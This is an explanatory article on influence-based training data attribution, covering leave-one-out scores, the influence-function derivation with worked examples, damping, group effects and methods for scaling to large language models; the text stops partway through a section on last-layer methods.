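# Influence-based explanations of AI predictions: what they reveal about training data and why non-experts find them hard to use

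## What an influence-based explanation is

An influence-based explanation identifies the training examples that most affected a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a classifier's decision on a loan or a passage written by a language model. It presents these examples as a short ranked list, with a score for each. Methods that score training examples by how much they contributed to a model's behaviour are called training data attribution. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes training data attribution as a form of explanation "grounded in data", in contrast to research that analyses a model's internal workings.

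Lending gives a compact case. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, built a mock-up of a bank's loan-recommendation tool from the German credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 records with a label of approval or refusal on each. The screen showed one of the model's errors next to the past applicants who mattered most to it. A simplified version, with invented figures, might run as follows. A woman asks for $4,000 over 36 months, and her checking account is overdrawn. The model puts the probability of "decline" at 70%, and the bank turns her down. The explanation lists five earlier applicants:

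| Past applicant | Loan | Checking account | Label in the training data | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,200, 36 months | overdrawn | decline | +0.012 |
| B | $9,500, 48 months | under $200 | decline | +0.009 |
| C | $3,900, 36 months | overdrawn | approve | −0.008 |
| D | $1,100, 12 months | none | approve | +0.005 |
| E | $6,000, 24 months | under $200 | decline | −0.004 |

Each number is only an estimate of how the model's output for her would differ if that one record had been missing from the training data. The model would put "decline" at about 69.2% without A and about 70.6% without C, instead of 70%.

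She cannot infer that the bank refused her because of A, since she would still be refused without it. Even without A, B and D, the probability would still be about 68% if their effects simply add up. Han and Ghosh (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, object to influence rankings in general because deleting the top examples is not guaranteed to change the decision. They designed an algorithm that searches for a set of examples whose removal would change it. On a toy dataset of 100 points, the algorithm had to delete 11, retraining as it went, to bring one misclassified point to the border between the two classes.

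The list also does not show whether the bank labelled A correctly, which of A's attributes mattered, or what the woman could do differently next time. A high score is not evidence of wrongdoing. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on generative models, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment.

### What training does

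A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loan model in the mock-up is a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant (loan amount, duration, age and so on) by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights are its parameters. It has a handful, while a large language model has billions. Training a model means searching for parameter values that make its outputs fit the examples.

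That search measures fit with the loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the target and low when it is close. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the target. A probability of 90% for the target gives a loss of 0.105, 70% gives 0.357, and 10% gives 2.303. The scores in the table are differences between losses of this kind.

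The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, measuring how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training program calculates the gradient on some of the examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues trained their model on 50 passes through their loan records.

Every record therefore adjusts the same few weights, and their final values are a compromise among all the records. No weight reflects applicant A's record alone, so nobody can look up which records produced a decision. Researchers instead ask what the model would have done without a particular record.

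### Leave-one-out retraining and the influence score

The direct way to answer is leave-one-out retraining. Train the model on all the data and measure its loss on the query, the single prediction that needs explaining. Then delete one training example, train again in the same way, and measure the loss on the query a second time. The score of training example $z$ for query $q$ is the difference:

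$$\text{score}(z,q) = L(q;\theta_{-z}) - L(q;\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on everything, and $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$. A positive score means that the loss rises when $z is removed, so $z$ moved the model towards the target and is called helpful. An example with a negative score is called harmful. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) also uses the names "proponents" and "opponents". These terms describe only an example's effect on the loss for one query, so a record with a wrong label can be helpful and an accurate one can be harmful.

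The sign also depends on the target. In the table the target is "decline", the model's actual output, so A is helpful because it supports the refusal. If a bank employee decides that the woman deserved the loan and recalculates with "approve" as the target, every sign flips and A becomes harmful. Both choices are legitimate, since, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, the target need not be the true answer. But a reader who does not know which target the developer used may read the list backwards. Sign conventions also differ between papers. The basic formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) measures the effect of giving an example more weight, so helpful examples have negative values unless the sign is reversed.

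Koh and Liang also give an example in which the scores are easy to interpret. They trained a model on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included only 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. To create a fault in the data, the researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones. Someone who knows that the model was wrong and what the signs mean can find the fault in the data from this list, but few lists are this clear.

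Scoring a whole dataset by leave-one-out retraining takes one training run per example, plus the original. This was feasible for Nguyen and colleagues' loan mock-up, which had about 800 training records and a tiny model, but it is impractical for a large language model. An influence function is a formula that estimates the effect of leaving out an example without retraining the model. It does this by calculating how the output would change if that example counted for slightly more or less.

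Even exact leave-one-out scores have two limits. First, they measure the effect of each example separately. If the bank holds two nearly identical records, deleting either one changes little because the other remains, so both get low scores even though the pair may matter a good deal. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a related group is often much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects. Second, many models start training from random parameter values and take the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. A difference between two single runs may therefore reflect the deleted record or only chance. For this reason, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that researchers should study the whole spread of outputs over many training runs.

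### Feature attribution, similar examples and keyword search

Feature attribution is the more familiar kind of explanation. It scores parts of the input, such as words, pixels or the entries on a loan form, and doesn't consider the training data. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies it to refusals of credit. The lender trains a model on past customers to predict default and refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. To explain a refusal, the method splits the prediction among the applicant's characteristics, using a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The woman in the example would learn how much her overdrawn account counted against her, but not where the model got that pattern. Looking only at features can also miss a problem, as in the hospital case. When Koh and Liang checked the model's weights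 for signs of trouble with children, 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

An influence-based explanation is hard to tell from a display of similar cases because the two look alike on screen. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, describes a loan officer considering an applicant called Robert. The officer sees three past customers with similarity scores of 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108. All three defaulted, and the officer decides to refuse Robert for the time being. The scores measure how closely each customer resembles Robert. They don't show what the lender's model would have done if it had been trained without those customers.

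A training example can strongly influence a prediction without resembling the case being predicted. Koh and Liang trained two image classifiers to tell dogs from fish and chose a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. In the simpler classifier, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from the photograph's. In the other, a neural network, some of the training images that most helped it classify the fish were of dogs. Part of the reason is that influence depends on how badly the model fits a training example as well as on what the example looks like. An odd or mislabelled example can therefore have much more influence than a close match that the model already fits well. Applicant D, who got a loan and has nothing in common with the woman, appears in the table for the same reason as the dogs.

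The term "training data attribution" is used both for measuring influence and for retrieving similar examples. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, the introduction to a software library for these methods, counts the retrieval of examples that a model represents as similar among the branches of training data attribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the term for this kind of retrieval, but describes the result as a stand-in for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account".

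Keyword search does not use the model at all, so it cannot show what the model learned from. The standard formula, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, counts each repetition of a word for less than the last, and adjusts for length so that long documents don't rank higher just for being long. BM25 is a useful baseline because if it finds the relevant training text as well as an influence method does, the influence method's extra computation has added nothing to that task. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines without attribution were sometimes enough.

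Some user studies also use the word "influence" in a different sense. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tests "input influence" explanations, a form of feature attribution that lists the applicant's own attributes with a weight for each. It also tests "case-based" explanations, which show the most similar case from the training data. These are example-based but don't use an influence score. *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) uses "input-influence" in the same sense as the 2018 paper, and its own explanations describe a dataset as a whole, for instance how its makers collected it and whom it covers. The findings of these studies may therefore not apply to a ranked list of influential examples.

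### From robust statistics to language models

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad data points can distort a result, where Frank Hampel published a paper on the "influence curve" in 1974. In ordinary line-fitting, as Hammoudeh and Lowd recount, a single stray point can move the line anywhere, and from the late 1970s R. Dennis Cook and others developed ways to find such points by working out how the result would change without them. The datasets were small; one classic study had 24 observations. Influence functions had been a way to check data, and in 2017 Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks to explain why a system made a given prediction. The largest models studied this way had 300 million parameters until 2023, when *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion.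 Researchers have since adapted it, according to *Concept Influence* (2026), for example by changing which behaviour of the model they trace back to the data. Developers also use attribution scores to choose training data, but *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a paper about that use, concludes that the distinctive value of attribution lies in explanation.

### Two questions and three kinds of user

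These explanations work if the scores are accurate, meaning that removing the examples would have the effect the scores predict, and if a person who sees the list can draw a correct conclusion from it. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the other. Accurate scores can mislead someone who concludes that applicant A caused her refusal, and the three defaulters on the loan officer's screen can be persuasive even without an influence calculation behind them.

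Hammoudeh and Lowd write that even laypersons can understand leave-one-out influence. That is plausible for the definition, because "what if this record had not been there?" is an ordinary question. But a layperson who understands the definition may still not be able to work out what an influence of +0.012 implies for a loan. Han and Ghosh are less optimistic about the field, describing most existing explanation techniques as complicated and meant for data scientists.

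How useful an influence-based explanation is depends on who reads it. Developers build the model, can inspect and change its training data, and know what a loss is. Domain professionals, such as loan officers and doctors, can judge whether a past case is comparable, but they usually have no hand in the model. Lay users have no training in machine learning, and often none in lending or medicine. They may use the system or, like the woman in the example, be subject to its decision. Published studies do not always separate these groups. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) groups a medical doctor with people who use chatbots in human resources as "end-users", and the 2024 loan mock-up was shown to people with experience of developing models, not to loan applicants.

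The difference also matters legally. Binns and colleagues point out that European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, and that American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. They expect the information that is useful to an expert to differ from what an affected person needs to hold a lender to account. For example, a developer who finds a mislabelled record can correct it and retrain the model, but the woman with the overdrawn account can't change applicant A's record.

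## How an influence function is derived, with a worked example

An influence function replaces the second training run with a calculation on the finished model. The derivation in Koh and Liang needs little beyond the calculus of small changes. In it, the trained parameters $\theta$ are those that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i;\theta)$$

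At the minimum the gradient of $R$ is zero, since otherwise a small step would still lower the average.

### From one record's weight to the loss on the query

Deleting a record from the training data is a discrete change, so it can't be differentiated. The derivation therefore gives the record $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, which can vary continuously, and finds the parameters that minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z;\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the original parameters. Each record already has weight $1/n$ in the average $R(\theta)$, so setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$ and gives the leave-one-out model $\theta_{-z}$.

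Write $\theta_\epsilon$ for the best parameters at a given $\epsilon$. The gradient must be zero there too:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z;\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Let $\Delta=\theta_\epsilon-\theta$ be the distance the parameters have moved. Over a short distance, a gradient is roughly its old value plus the Hessian times $\Delta$. The old gradient of $R$ was zero, which leaves

$$(H+\epsilon H_z)\,\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,g_z$$

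Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, $H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z$ alone, and $g_z$ is the gradient on $z$. The standard derivation drops $\epsilon H_z\Delta$ because it is the product of two small quantities. Solving for the movement gives $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}g_z$. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ is the many-parameter version of dividing by $H$.

The last step goes from the parameters to the query. If $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the query, a small movement $\Delta$ changes that loss by about $g_q^\top\Delta$, which is each parameter's movement times the loss's sensitivity to it, added up. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the influence function:

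$$\text{score}(z,q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\;g_q^\top\,H^{-1}\,g_z$$

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in this form in *Under the Influence* and then drop the factor $1/n$, as many papers do. This doesn't change the ranking, but the numbers are no longer predicted changes in loss.

### What each factor does

The training gradient $g_z$ measures how strongly the record pulls on the parameters, and in which direction. In a logistic regression such as the loan model, it is the model's error on the record multiplied by the record's entries. Suppose a past applicant's record is labelled "decline". If one model gives "decline" a 95% probability for that record, its error is 0.05. If another model gives it only 40%, the error is 0.60 and the gradient is twelve times as large.

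The query gradient $g_q$ measures how much each parameter matters for this prediction. A training record can strongly affect a weight and still have a score near zero if the prediction doesn't depend on that weight.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. Where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the other records, so a given gradient from $z$ moves them less than it would where the loss is nearly flat. This helps to explain why the four children dominated the scores in the hospital example. Hardly any other record affected the weight for being a child, and Koh and Liang confirmed that this one weight contributed much of the children's influence.

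Leaving out the Hessian changes the influence scores. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the scores for one image of a 7 with and without the Hessian. Without it, every training image of a 7 was helpful and every 1 was harmful, but when it was included, many of the harmful images were 7s. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found a similar difference with a logistic regression on pictures of clothing. The ranking from the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single training step on each picture, which doesn't use the Hessian.

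### A model with one parameter

A simple model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input and is trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a value $y$ is $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on $y$ is $\theta-y$, so at $\theta=4$ the four gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6, which sum to zero because the total loss is at its minimum. With four records and a Hessian of 1, the formula reduces to the query's gradient times the record's gradient, divided by 4.

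| Query | Record removed | New θ, predicted | New θ, retrained | Change in loss, predicted | Change in loss, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the query is 1, the record 10 is harmful because it keeps the mean far above 1, and the record 2 is helpful. The formula gets both signs right and the sizes roughly right. When the query is 3, the formula predicts an improvement that does not occur.

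The derivation twice replaced a curve with a straight line, once for the parameters and once for the loss on the query. Koh, Ang and colleagues split the error in a similar way in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), and both parts are easy to see in this example.

The parameter moves further than predicted because the record with value 10 supplied a quarter of the curvature, and the formula still includes that quarter after the record is removed. The derivation dropped the term that corrects for this, $\epsilon H_z\Delta$. Restoring it turns the predicted shift of −1.5 into −1.5/(1 − ¼) = −2, which is exact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the same correction holds throughout linear regression. The true shift is the estimate divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the record's leverage, which measures how much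 the model's fit at that record depends on the record itself.

Leverages in an ordinary linear regression add up to the number of parameters. With 10 weights and 800 records, the average leverage is 0.0125, so the typical correction is little more than 1%. But an unusual record can have a much higher leverage. Hu and colleagues prove that the formula can then fail to identify the most influential record, even in linear regression. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) apply the same kind of correction to logistic regression and find that the uncorrected formula is least accurate when the model has about as many parameters as examples, or more.

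The other error comes from the shape of the loss. For the query 1, the loss falls more and more slowly as $\theta$ drops from 4 to 2. At the initial slope of 3, a drop of 2 would lower the loss by 6, but the flattening reduces this by 2, so the actual change is −4.0. The formula's −4.5 is close partly by luck, because it understates the shift in $\theta$ and ignores the flattening, and these two errors partly cancel. When the record 2 is removed instead, the errors add up and the estimate is about a third too low.

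The query 3 lies between the old $\theta$ and the new one. As $\theta$ drops from 4, the loss falls to zero at 3 and then climbs back to its starting value. The tangent line at $\theta=4$ misses this turn and continues the initial fall. Correcting only the parameter shift therefore makes the predicted change in loss worse, at −2. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the uncorrected shift and add the curvature of the query's loss, which gives −0.375 here. Using both corrections gives the true change, 0.

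This error would mislead someone reading a ranked list. For the query 3, the record 10 ranks first by size of score, with −1.5 against +0.75 for the record 1. In actual retraining the 10 ranks last, because removing it doesn't change the loss, while removing the 1 raises the loss by 1.5. The score does correctly indicate that giving the 10 slightly less weight would lower the loss on 3. Li and colleagues argue that removing a record and reweighting it are different questions, and in their experiments the exact answers to the two produced different rankings.

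The formula also gives adding a record and removing it equal and opposite effects, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes. In the example, it predicts a shift of 1.5 in either direction, but adding a second 10 raises $\theta$ by 1.2, and removing the original 10 lowers it by 2. Koh and Liang give a related formula for editing a record, which uses the difference between the new and old gradients. If the 10 was a typing error for 1, that formula gives a corrected $\theta$ of 1.75, which is exactly the new mean because the edit does not change the curvature.

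### Which assumptions neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that removing one record is a small change. The one-parameter model meets all but the last of these assumptions. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights and plenty of data comes close to meeting all four. Neural networks usually violate the first three and can also violate the fourth.

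The usual derivation assumes a single minimum, but many different parameter values fit a large network's training data about equally well, and the random starting values help decide which of them training finds. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that retraining from scratch can therefore end at very different parameters, while the formula only describes parameters near those of the existing model. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, show that the derivation doesn't need a single minimum. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian there is invertible, the reweighted problem has a solution nearby, which the formula approximates, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it.

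**Training to convergence.** Developers often stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped at $\theta=5$, before reaching its final value of 4. Removing the 2 should raise $\theta$. But if training resumed without it, $\theta$ would fall to 4.67, because the extra training lowers $\theta$ by 1 and removing the 2 raises it by only 0.67. Bae and colleagues call the effect of the extra training a nuisance for anyone who wants to know what the record did, and they consider the formula arguably more useful than retraining in this respect.

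The derivation requires an invertible Hessian. Suppose the model predicted $a+b$ instead of $\theta$. Any pair that adds up to 4 would fit equally well, so raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount would not change the loss. The curvature in that direction is zero, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports this problem in networks with more parameters than the data can determine, whose Hessians have several directions of zero or almost zero curvature. A network that has not reached a minimum can also have directions of negative curvature, in which moving the parameters would lower the loss further.

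**The formula assumes a small change.** Changing the weight of a single record is usually a small change in a dataset of a million, but a large one in a dataset of four. Li and colleagues measured the effect in their logistic regression by giving single pictures more and more extra weight. The more weight they added, the less the formula's ranking agreed with the exact one. Neural networks add another difficulty, because each training step starts where the previous one ended. Schioppa and colleagues prove that a slight change in one record's weight can grow over a long run until a straight-line estimate no longer applies. They consider this the most serious problem because the others have at least partial remedies.

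### Damping

The usual remedy for a Hessian without an inverse is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then uses $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A flat direction now has curvature $\lambda$ instead of zero, so the formula can divide by it.

Koh and Liang used a damping term of $\lambda=0.01$ for a network that had not converged. Where the curvature is 10, damping changes the result by a tenth of a percent. Where the curvature is 0.001, the undamped formula multiplies the gradient by 1,000, while the damped formula multiplies it by only 91. Damping barely affects the steep directions but sharply reduces the contribution of the flat ones, which can change the ranking of training examples. The one-parameter model has only one direction, so $\lambda=1$ would halve every score without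 changing the ranking.

Damping loses information because it shrinks the contribution of flat directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) separated the contributions of steep and flat directions and found the flat ones essential to good estimates. But too little damping leaves some directions with negative curvature. In Schioppa and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier, the most negative curvature was about −5, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 5 to make every direction positive, whereas the values they consider reasonable are around 0.0001. A common solution, also used in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, is to damp an approximation called the Gauss–Newton Hessian. This approximation treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters, and with the usual losses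 it never has negative curvature.

Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it has the same effect as retraining with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$ on moving from the trained parameters $\theta$ to new ones $\theta'$. The damped formula therefore estimates the effect of this penalized retraining, rather than ordinary leave-one-out retraining. A larger $\lambda$ makes the straight-line estimate of penalized retraining more accurate, because the parameters move less, but takes it further from the effect of ordinary retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also derives the damped formula, starting from a probability distribution over parameter values, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the distribution concentrates around the trained ones.

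The derivation does not determine the value of $\lambda$, so someone has to choose it. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a way to choose it without retraining any models. A person who sees only the finished list cannot tell that a different $\lambda$ might have put other examples at the top.

### Why single scores don't add up to a group's effect

Users may want to add up the scores of several influential examples to estimate their combined effect. The formula always allows this because it sums the gradients of the examples in a group. Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the straight-line approximation, and that the effects of retraining are not additive.

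An example with near-duplicates shows the difference. Suppose a model has a weight $w$ that applies only to loans for farm machinery, and the training data contain two such loans. They are so alike that we can treat them as copies, each with the value 10. Training minimises the sum of their losses, each $\tfrac12(10-w)^2$, plus a penalty of $\tfrac14w^2$ on large weights, which gives $w=8$. The query is a third farm loan, also with the value 10.

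| Removed | New w, predicted | New w, retrained | Change in loss, predicted | Change in loss, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 7.2 | 6.67 | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| Both copies | 6.4 | 0 | +3.2 | +48 |

While one copy remains, it keeps $w$ fairly high, but once both are gone, only the penalty acts on $w$ and the model loses everything it had learned about farm loans. Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression, removing $c$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$, moves the prediction exactly $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times as far as removing one. In the example $h$ is 0.4, so removing both copies moves $w$ six times as far as removing one. The ratio grows without bound as $ch$ approaches 1.

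The corrections that helped in the one-parameter model are not enough here. Rescaling each record's shift by its leverage puts $w$ at 5.33 after both removals, and adding the curvature of the query's loss to the original estimate raises the predicted change from 3.2 to about 4.5. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee for their method doesn't cover copies, because it assumes that different records affect the model in largely unrelated directions. The example is extreme because no other record affects the weight. In less contrived tests on six combinations of datasets and models, Heo and colleagues' correction tracked the effect of removing groups much better than plain sums did.

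Summing the single scores of the near-duplicates gives a figure that is far too low for the effect of removing them and far too high for the effect of adding them. Before the bank had any farm loans, $w$ was 0 and only the weak penalty limited how far it could move. The formula predicts that each copy would raise $w$ by 20, or 40 for the pair. In fact, the first copy raises it to 6.67 and the second only to 8.

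Records can also cancel each other out. Hu and colleagues construct a linear regression in which removing the two records with the largest positive effects changes the prediction less than removing one of them alone. Choosing the two highest-scoring records would therefore give the wrong pair even if each score were exact. Recomputing the scores after each deletion catches some of these interactions but takes more computation.

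Sums are often more useful than these examples suggest. When Koh and colleagues removed groups of related records from real datasets and retrained logistic regressions, the sums were often far from the actual effects in size but ranked the groups in nearly the right order. They could not show that this must happen, and they constructed artificial data on which the sum had the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate. In the loan table, removing A, B and D together might change the woman's 70% by much more than the two percentage points their scores add up to, especially if A and B are near-duplicates.

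## What the calculation costs and how it is made cheaper

Scoring a million examples by leave-one-out retraining takes a million training runs. An influence function avoids these runs, but its formula uses the Hessian and the gradients of the training examples, both of which are enormous for a language model.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes per number, storing it would take roughly 100 million terabytes. The gradient for one example has 7 billion entries and takes 14 gigabytes, so the gradients for a million examples take 14,000 terabytes. If each gradient is compressed to 65,536 numbers, all million take about 131 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop.

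Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that renting a terabyte of storage costs about $0.03 an hour and renting an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) used in AI data centres, costs about $4 an hour. At that storage price, keeping the full gradients would cost $420 an hour, and keeping the compressed ones would cost less than half a cent an hour.

The order of multiplication also affects how much computation is needed. In the formula $g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$, the first two factors don't depend on the training example, so a program can multiply the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian once and reuse the result. It then takes the dot product of that result with each training gradient, multiplying matching entries and adding them up. This requires one difficult multiplication per query instead of one per training example. But the program still needs every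 training gradient, and getting them all takes about as much computation as one pass of training. Choe and colleagues estimate that this often costs more than $1 million for a large language model.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

Early work on neural networks used iterative solvers, which find $H^{-1}v$ for a list of numbers $v$ without writing down $H$. Koh and Liang used one called LiSSA, which starts with $r=v$ and repeatedly replaces $r$ with $v+r-\alpha Hr$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose there is one parameter, the curvature $H$ is 4, $v$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then $r$ goes from 1 to 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and eventually settles at 2.5. Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives 0.25, which is 1 divided by 4.

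Each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and flat directions need many rounds. With a curvature of 0.01 instead of 4, a thousand rounds cover only about 63% of the distance to the solution. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that accurate results often take thousands of rounds, and the solver has to start again for every query. Stopping early understates the contribution of flat directions, much as damping does.

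A later solver, Arnoldi iteration, keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared it with EK-FAC, described below, on a small language model. Arnoldi needed about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC for each pair of query and training example, and its estimates were poor.

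**Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian. TracIn (2020) takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and adds up the results. Simpler versions use only the final model. Leaving out the Hessian amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions, and it can change the ranking considerably, as it did for Koh and Liang's handwritten digits. Many later versions also divide by the lengths of the two gradients, so that an example with an unusually large gradient doesn't rank first for every query. Gradient similarity is still used in 2026 because it requires only the gradients.

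K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the Hessian in a form small enough to store and invert. Researchers first developed it to speed up training. For each layer of a neural network, K-FAC replaces the layer's share of the Hessian with two smaller tables, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its share of the Hessian has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two tables have about 34 million in total. Inverting each table separately is enough to invert the layer's approximate Hessian.

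K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC, introduced in 2018, corrects part of the error by measuring the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions instead of deriving it from the two tables. This correction takes another pass over the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their 2026 experiments because it did not clearly improve the results.

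Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but a developer does it only once per model. EK-FAC let *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reach 52 billion parameters, although the calculation covered only one type of layer and treated the rest of the model as fixed. Most of the remaining computation went into the training gradients, and the researchers tried two ways to reduce it. The first was a keyword search that picked 10,000 candidate passages per query, so the program computed gradients only for those. This biases the result, because a passage that shares few words with the query never becomes a candidate, however much it influenced the model. The second was to compress the gradients of hundreds of queries until they fitted in memory together. The program then computed each training gradient once, compared it with all the queries and discarded it. Saving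 the full training gradients would not have helped, because reading them from disk takes longer than computing them again.

### Compressing the gradients

Compressing gradients makes it practical to store them. Random projection turns a gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, each a random mixture of all the original entries. Using the same mixtures for every gradient roughly preserves their dot products. TRAK applied this method to attribution in 2023. Compression loses some detail, and shorter lists lose more.

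Choe and colleagues calculate that the table of mixing weights alone takes up 128 terabytes when the gradients of a model with 8 billion parameters are projected down to about 4,000 numbers. Their method, LoGra, cuts this to about one gigabyte by using the same structure as K-FAC. It compresses a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately and then multiplies the two short lists, so it never has to build the full gradient.

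LoGra was tested on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, with a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. At the measured speed, computing and saving the compressed gradients would take one A100 GPU about 59 hours and cost about $240. The saved gradients filled 3.5 terabytes. The table shows what the measured speeds imply for the queries that follow.

| Method | Queries scored together | Time on one A100 | Cost per query |
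|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 176 hours | $176 |
| LoGra | 4 | 1.3 hours | $1.35 |
| LoGra | 256 | 1.7 hours | $0.03 |

EK-FAC is slow here because it recomputes every training gradient for each batch of queries. LoGra only reads saved gradients, and reading them takes most of the time, so another 252 queries add less than half an hour.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored every passage in a training corpus instead of a sample, without a keyword filter. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the corpus, which contains 160 billion tokens divided into 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, saves 65,536 numbers per passage, or about 48 terabytes in total at two bytes per number. Before compressing a gradient, it divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradients,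 so that a few extreme parameters don't dominate. It then applies a small approximate Hessian built partly from the training passages and partly from the queries. The queries are included to reduce the effect of whatever they have in common, such as the wording of a question template, so a passage's score for one query depends on which other queries the researcher included.

Later work combines these ideas. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues fitted K-FAC to compressed gradients. Their models were no larger than GPT-2 medium, but they still scored only samples of about 5 million sentences because the full corpus would have required too much computation.

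### Using only part of the model

Another way to shorten the gradient is to leave out most of the parameters. Representer points, a 2018 method, use only the last layer of a network. The method expresses a prediction as a sum with one term per training example. Each term is a weight for that example multiplied by its similarity to the query, measured at the last layer.

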